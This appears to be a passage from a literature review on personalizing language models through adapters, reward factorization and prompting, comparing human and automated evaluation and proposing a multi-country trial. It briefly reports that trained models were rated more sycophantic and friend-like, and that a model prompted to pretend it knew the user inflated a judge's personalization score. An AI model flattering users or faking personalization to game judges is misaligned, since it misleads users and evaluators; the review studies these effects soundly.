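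LINEUP came first on all six tasks, so a private adapter isn't necessary for good results here. But the prompting baseline was weak. On news categories, prompting with one retrieved record beat a private adapter by 81.7% to 80.1%, and LINEUP's half-point lead over retrieval is no larger than its variation between runs. In the original OPPU experiments, which used the same base model and nearly the same setup, prompting with four retrieved records reached 83.2% on that task, a point above LINEUP. It also reached 62.2% on film tags, which would cut LINEUP's lead over retrieval there from nine points to about two. LINEUP would still lead on paper titles.

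The eight numbers also added only 1.1 points of LINEUP's 17.5-point gain over the shared model on film tags. Without them, it still scored 63.4%. Choosing the candidate factors at random for each user cut the score to 49.7%, and ignoring the current question cut it to 58.5%. So most of the improvement comes from using someone's history to choose among parts that everybody shares. Increasing the code from two numbers to eight helped slightly, but larger codes didn't help consistently.

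### Storage and new users

Sharing most of the weights greatly reduces storage. LINEUP calculates these figures at two bytes per weight, excluding the base model.

| Method | Shared by everyone | Added per user | Total for 1,024 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPPU | 12.6 MB | 8.4 MB | 8.6 GB |
| P2P | 615 MB | none | 615 MB |
| LINEUP | 151 MB | 16 bytes | 151 MB |

LINEUP takes less space than OPPU once there are at least 17 users. For a million users, OPPU would need 8.4 terabytes and LINEUP about 167 megabytes. The 16 bytes cover only the code, but LINEUP also uses the user's history to choose factors. A provider could presumably store that history as the 256-number summary the router uses, which would add about 500 bytes. P2P generates adapters when needed instead of storing them, but it still needs the user's profile and past records.

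LINEUP also did better for new users. The table shows results when each method had only a user's earliest record and when it had all of the user's records.

| | News, one record | News, all records | Headlines, one record | Headlines, all records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 78.3% | 78.3% | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| Retrieval | 75.0% | 81.7% | 0.192 | 0.198 |
| OPPU | 79.3% | 80.1% | 0.215 | 0.216 |
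| LINEUP | 80.6% | 82.2% | 0.219 | 0.222 |

On news categories, retrieval with a single record was worse than no personalization, because that record is often irrelevant. LINEUP gained 2.3 points from a single record.

The results on headline generation are suspicious. OPPU scored 0.215 after training on one headline and 0.216 after training on a full history, which averages 270 records. If the adapter were learning a writer's style, it should learn much more from 270 headlines than from one. The improvement over the shared model probably comes mainly from a little extra training on how headlines look, which any user's headline could provide. In the original experiments, OPPU's adapter reached only 0.191 on this task. Training each user's adapter on someone else's headline would show whether this explanation is right, but Sui and colleagues don't report that test for headlines.

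They also derive a condition for when it pays to fit a user's code. In a simplified version of the problem, adjusting one number in the code reduces the expected error only if

$$(q+2\rho)\,\mathbb{E}[d^2]>\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the first guess and the user's best value, $q$ is how strongly that number affects the error, $\rho$ is the penalty for moving away from the first guess, $\sigma^2$ is the noise, and $n$ is the number of examples. With $q=1$, $\sigma=1$ and no penalty, a user whose best value is typically 0.5 from the guess needs more than 4 examples, and one at 0.2 needs more than 25. The better the shared system's first guess, the less reason there is to train anything for that person.

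The first guess for a new user is good only if the training set includes similar users. In the P2P experiments, training on 20% of the users worked almost as well as training on all of them. Drawing users from 50 clusters instead of 10 raised the F1 score for unusual users from about 0.51 to 0.56. A developer who wants to serve an underrepresented community should therefore recruit people unlike those already in the training set before adding more who resemble them.

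Augenstein and colleagues expect people unlike anyone in the training data to need an adapter trained on their own records. The P2P results support this only for ratings, where OPPU was the best method for unusual users. On the classification tasks, OPPU was slightly less accurate for these users than the shared adapter.

### Privacy

A private adapter could let users keep their history to themselves. In OPPU's simplest version, a user downloads the shared model and trains the adapter on their own machine. Adding retrieved records or a profile improves the results but exposes that information if a provider runs the model. Few people can train a model with 7 billion weights at home, so Augenstein and colleagues generate the adapter on the phone.

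Generators and shared banks have a different problem, because someone must first train them on many people's records. For a commercial product, Augenstein and colleagues propose federated learning inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a server that even its operator can't inspect. Differential privacy, which adds noise so that the trained model reveals little about any one person, would give further protection, but they leave testing it to future work.

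An adapter is also a compressed record of its user. P2P warns that someone might reverse-engineer a generated adapter to infer sensitive facts, but doesn't test whether this is possible. LINEUP's eight numbers presumably reveal less than four million weights would, although the paper notes that the histories, codes and shared parts still need protection.

### Groups as a middle level

*PROPER* (2025) adds a group level between the whole population and the individual user. It first trains one LoRA adapter on everyone and freezes it, then trains and freezes a mixture of LoRA experts for groups of users, and finally trains a private adapter for each user. Each level only has to learn what the previous one did not capture. As with blending group and overall averages, a group level helps if members resemble each other and have too few records of their own.

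There is little evidence that individuals fall into such groups. OPPU compared 100 users' private adapters and found cosine similarities of about 0.4 to 0.7. On a classification task, some users' adapters were more alike than others, but on a writing task the similarities were fairly uniform, which suggests no clear groups. The high overall similarity is hard to interpret because, if all the adapters started from the same random matrix $A$, their weights would be similar before any training. LINEUP avoided this problem by comparing the product $BA$, but it looked for shared directions, and people can vary along the same directions without forming groups.

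LINEUP also works without assigning anyone to a group. A user can share one factor with some people and another factor with others, which suits the earlier finding that demographic groups capture little of how individuals differ. Groups would matter most for someone with no history, when country or age may be the only information available.

LaMP can't show whether national or demographic adapters would help such a person, because its records don't include users' countries or ages. PRISM has both profiles and individual ratings, so researchers could use it to test LINEUP with an added national level and compare that level with one built from random groups of the same size. They could then measure how many of a user's own ratings are needed before the national level stops helping.

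## What real users and human judges say

Researchers seldom show people a model's answers and ask which they prefer, although this is the only direct test of whether people want those answers. *Small Is Enough* (2026), for example, trained a LoRA adapter to rewrite text in one person's style, but has no completed human ratings and no comparison with prompting.

Finding people whose earlier judgments are on record, and running a live model adapted to each of them, is harder than paying them. Kirk and colleagues paid their 530 returning PRISM participants £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes, or about £5,500 in total.

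### PRISM participants judge their own models

Each participant talked to all four models side by side, without knowing which was which. They did this four times, once each on a subject of their choice, their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. They picked their favourite opening answer, continued each set of conversations for at least two minutes, and then rated the models from 0 to 100.

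| Model | Favourite opening answer | Average rating, compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Person's own embedding | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Personal information in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training achieved three quarters of the gain in ratings. Personal embeddings added 1.5 points, a difference statistically significant for ratings but not for first choices or final rankings. The two trained models used the same LoRA settings and wrote opening answers of about the same length, so neither settings nor length explains the gap. But no participant talked to a model using someone else's embedding, so the extra 1.5 points could come from knowing the person, from the roughly 410,000 weights in the shared bank of embeddings, or from the different training objective.

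Prompting did badly partly because it produced short answers. The prompted models' opening answers averaged 262 characters, against 306 for the generic model and 355 for the trained ones. Each extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being a participant's favourite by 1.57. After adjustment for length, prompting no longer did significantly worse than the generic model on choices and rankings, while the personal embedding kept its lead over the generic model.

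The kind of information in the prompt also seems to matter. Prompts with only demographic details led to an average rating of 52. Prompts that added the person's stated preferences and a summary of their past choices led to 59, about the same as the generic model. The tests used Llama models with 8 or 70 billion weights, and Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better in the strongest assistants.

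People can rate an answer highly for reasons other than how well it matches their values. On a ten-point scale, an automated grader scored the trained models 0.5 points higher than the others for sycophancy and 0.6 points higher for acting like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to answers with either trait, even after adjustment for length.

The experiment also says little about separate populations. Only 14 participants were born in Asia, 14 in the Middle East and 49 in Africa.

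### Learning a user's weights from 15 choices

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, treat each user's reward as a weighted sum of reward functions that everyone shares:

$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\lambda_i^j\,\phi^j(x,y)$$

The functions $\phi^j$ score an answer on qualities such as length or formality, and the weights $\lambda_i^j$ record how much user $i$ cares about each one. Suppose a user's weights are 1 for brevity and −0.5 for formality. A short, formal answer that scores 2 on both has a reward of 1. A long, informal answer that scores −1 for brevity and −2 for formality has a reward of 0. This user picks the short answer 73% of the time under the Bradley–Terry formula.

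Training learns the functions and the weights together from many people's choices. It starts from a matrix with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers, and finds a small number of patterns that approximately reproduce the matrix. For a new user, the functions stay fixed and only a handful of weights must be learned.

The system can also choose which questions to ask. It looks for the pair of answers with the largest value of

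$$\sqrt{d^\top H^{-1} d},\qquad d=\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)$$

where $H$ measures how much the user's earlier choices have revealed about each combination of qualities. If the first five questions were all about length, the next might contrast a formal answer with a casual one. In tests with simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

Shenfeld and colleagues then tested the method on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in science or technology at Harvard and MIT. Each made 15 choices to set their weights, then 15 test choices between a plain one-paragraph answer from GPT-4o and a personalized revision of it. Volunteers preferred the revisions 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). Some chose them almost every time, while others were close to indifferent.

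This shows that a few choices can be enough to produce answers people like better, but not that the answers had to be personal. GPT-4o wrote a baseline answer, then revised it into candidates with different styles, and the reward function picked one. If most of the volunteers liked confident, engaging prose, a single revision in that style would also have beaten the original. Showing each volunteer a revision chosen for someone else would have tested this. The shared reward functions came from 84 simulated users, defined by traits such as humour, politeness and length, so the experiment tested style more than values.

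*FSPO* (2025) reports a larger human test with a similar gap. The method trains a model on simulated users so that it can adapt to a new person from a few of their choices, given in the prompt. Fifty people recruited online, spread evenly across genders and continents, answered 11 questions each. They preferred the personalized answers 68% of the time over the base model's, and 72% of the time over those of a model fine-tuned on diverse viewpoints.

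With simulated users and an automated judge, the main version of the method beat the base model 83% of the time, so the advantage may be smaller with real people. In the same simulation, a model trained with an ordinary preference method, apparently without user information, won 72% of the time, and putting a true description of the user in the prompt won 91%. The human test included neither of these alternatives. It also covered preferences, such as how someone likes to travel, rather than values.

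### Annotators who judge for someone else

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* used 550 real conversations from 50 users, mostly taken from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. The study tested a common way of personalizing through text, not adapters or mixtures of experts. This method extracts facts about a user from old conversations, selects the relevant ones, and gives them to a model that writes the answer.

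Problems appeared at each step. Annotators found fault with an additional 22% of the extracted facts when the conversations were real instead of simulated. Over half of the doubtful facts were overgeneralizations, such as concluding from one translation request that someone was learning French. The annotators considered about 20% of the facts relevant to a new question, while language models selected 40–60%. For example, one model selected a user's creativity as relevant to explaining the difference between a mode and a scale in music.

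In the last step, annotators compared 80 pairs of answers, one generic and one personalized, and rated each pair separately for every relevant fact, producing 1,101 ratings. In 54.6% of the ratings, the personalized answer tied with or was worse than the generic one, even though people had already checked that the facts were relevant. The average rating was 3.18 on a scale where 3 is neutral, so personalization helped very slightly overall.

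Five automated judges gave higher ratings, with averages from 3.41 to 4.02. Their ratings correlated with the annotators' average ratings at 0.11 to 0.38, and reward models trained on the annotators' ratings reached about 0.3. Disagreement among the annotators explains part of these low correlations, since their own ratings correlated at only 0.325 with each other. If that figure is typical, a fourth annotator's ratings would correlate at about 0.44 with the average of the other three, and a perfect judge of the consensus would reach about 0.77. The best automated judge was therefore close to the level of one extra annotator, but well below the 0.77 of a perfect judge.

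The three annotators were hired workers, not the users the answers were meant for. They saw a list of facts about a user and judged which answer suited each fact. The user might have found the personalized answer more helpful, or more intrusive, than the annotators did.

Two of the findings probably apply to adapters and experts as well. A router that infers someone's background from their conversations would be prone to the same overgeneralizations, and a national adapter that is always active could affect answers to questions where nationality is irrelevant. The 54.6% figure doesn't apply directly, because a model that reads facts in its prompt may repeat them awkwardly, whereas an adapter can change an answer without mentioning the user.

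### The audit of CuMA's judge

Sun and colleagues checked the GPT-4o judge behind CuMA's win rates against five researchers with backgrounds in sociology and computer science. The researchers reviewed 100 samples from Community Alignment and PRISM, without knowing which system wrote each answer or what GPT-4o had decided. Agreement on CuMA was 0.84 on Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

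where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers preferred CuMA to the base model in 74% of cases and GPT-4o did in 78%. Ignoring ties, chance agreement at those rates is 63%, so a kappa of 0.84 means that they agreed on about 94 of the 100 cases.

The researchers agreed closely on whether each answer reflected the target culture's values according to the World Values Survey, including the culture's position on the traditional–secular and survival–self-expression dimensions. Sun and colleagues had told them not to give personal preferences, to avoid subjective bias, so their agreement doesn't show what members of a culture want from a chatbot. An answer that suited a secular Brazilian could lose marks because it didn't match Brazil's position in the survey.

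The audit is also too small to rank the best systems. The researchers gave HydraLoRA, which routes by content alone, a win rate of 68%, only six cases behind CuMA. GPT-4o gave all six systems in the audit win rates 3 to 5 points higher than the researchers did.

Sun and colleagues also report that the judge matched recorded labels 83.3% of the time on Community Alignment and 89.8% on PRISM. If those labels are users' own choices, these results are much more relevant than the audit, but the PRISM figure is surprisingly high. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, the best reward model predicted only 61.8% of PRISM choices. Kirk and colleagues found that participants' ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on roughly 79% of pairs. The judge may have been given easier pairs, in which one answer was clearly better.

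Other audits also lack judgments from the users themselves. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine computer science graduate students read users' profiles and made 419 comparisons on their behalf. An automated judge agreed with the students' majority 90% of the time. This supports using the judge in place of graduate students, but not in place of the users.

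### How automated judges go wrong

Automated judges can give high scores to responses that only seem personalized. When *APM* (2026) told a model to write as if it knew the user well, without giving it any information about them, an automated judge's personalization score rose by 369%. The benchmark avoids this problem by randomly assigning preferences to simulated users, so that half favor a given style and half favor its opposite. A model that ignores the user then scores 5.5 out of 10 on average, however biased the judge is.

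Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each PRISM participant, using the person's profile and stated values. After reading the real conversations, it identified the person's favourite of the four models 40% of the time, against 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. GPT-4o reproduced most of the overall ranking, but it reversed the comparison that matters most for personalization by placing pooled training above personal embeddings.

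When the simulated users held their own conversations instead, they recovered the right order but identified individual favourites only 32% of the time. List position also strongly affected their choices. They ranked the first model best in 45% of trials and the last in 7%, whereas real participants chose each position between 23% and 29% of the time.

People and automated judges can disagree about whether a method helps. Shenfeld and colleagues gave a model the instructions that PRISM participants had written for an ideal assistant. An automated judge simulating those participants preferred the resulting answers to ordinary ones 62% of the time. When Kirk and colleagues put the same kind of instructions in prompts, along with demographics and a summary, real participants rated the answers no higher than the generic model's. The base models and the rest of the prompts differed, so the comparison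 isn't controlled, but it gives reason to doubt a modest win rate from a simulated user.

Using several simulators does not remove the problem. *Wrong Together* (2026) points out that they can agree because they share the same error. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) concludes that agreement between simulators cannot replace a human check for claims about real users.

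### Public products

According to Kirk and colleagues, public assistants usually personalize by adding a user's custom instructions or summaries of past chats to the prompt. No research paper seems to report a public assistant that gives countries or communities their own adapters or experts, though companies may have tried this without publishing the results.

The closest published examples come from recommendation and advertising. *L2Rec* (2026) adapted a language model's parameters to represent users and posts on a social platform with about 1.5 million daily users. In a month-long live test, clicks rose by 9.2% and replies by 3.2%. *HLLM-Creator* (2025) sorted users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, into 256 groups and generated advertising titles for the groups most likely to respond. These systems show that companies can adapt to users or groups at scale, but a click on an advertisement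 is weak evidence of whether an assistant respects someone's values.

Users may also object to a system that infers their group. On average, PRISM participants scored the acceptability of personalization at 74 out of 100 when it was based on their ratings or stated preferences, and at 52.5 when it inferred what they want from sources such as demographics, chat history or psychological traits.

### A trial that would settle the question

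No published trial seems to have asked people from several populations to rate answers from both a model with a separate component for each population and a shared model given the same information. Such a trial could reuse most of the method from Kirk and colleagues' experiment, but it would need different models.

The populations should share a language. Otherwise, a French adapter could beat a Brazilian one among French users just by writing better French. English speakers in India, Nigeria, South Africa, Britain and the United States would be one possibility. Researchers would collect the same number of comparisons in each country and train five versions from the same base model:

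| Version | What it knows about the user's country | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Nothing | One for everyone |
| Shared, with country | Country named in the prompt during training and use | One for everyone |
| Own country | Country named in the prompt and used to select the adapter | One per country |
| Wrong country | Correct country in the prompt, wrong adapter | Another country's |
| Random groups | Country named in the prompt | One per random group of annotators |

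The key comparison is between "own country" and "shared, with country". Both have the same information, so a difference would show what separate weights add. The shared adapter should have rank 40 to match the total number of weights in five adapters of rank 8. A second shared adapter of rank 8 would match the number of weights active for each answer. The wrong-country version tests whether an adapter has learned something specific to its country. The random groups are the control that Orlikowski and colleagues used for rating prediction. To test a mixture-of-experts, researchers could replace the adapters with experts and give the router the correct country, a wrong one or a random group.

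The raters should be people from each country who supplied no training data, because a national adapter is supposed to serve them too. They should write some of their own questions, since these are what they would ask an assistant. They should also rate answers to a common set of questions, so that differences between groups can't come from differences in what they asked. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) had people from different social groups rate the same answers to the same prompts. All versions of the model should write answers of similar length.

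Such a trial would have to be much larger than Kirk and colleagues' to give results for each country. Their comparisons had a standard error of about 0.67 points with 530 people. At that level of noise, detecting a 1.5-point difference with 80% probability would take about 880 people per country, or 4,400 across five countries. Paying them at the same rate would cost about £46,000, not counting the cost of the training data. About 210 people per country would be enough to detect a 3-point difference.

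Some of the participants should also use their assigned model for several weeks, because people may tire of flattery they reward in a short conversation. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) shows that research on this scale is feasible. Researchers altered how strongly a model sought a relationship with its users, and 2,028 people signed up for the repeated-exposure part of the study.
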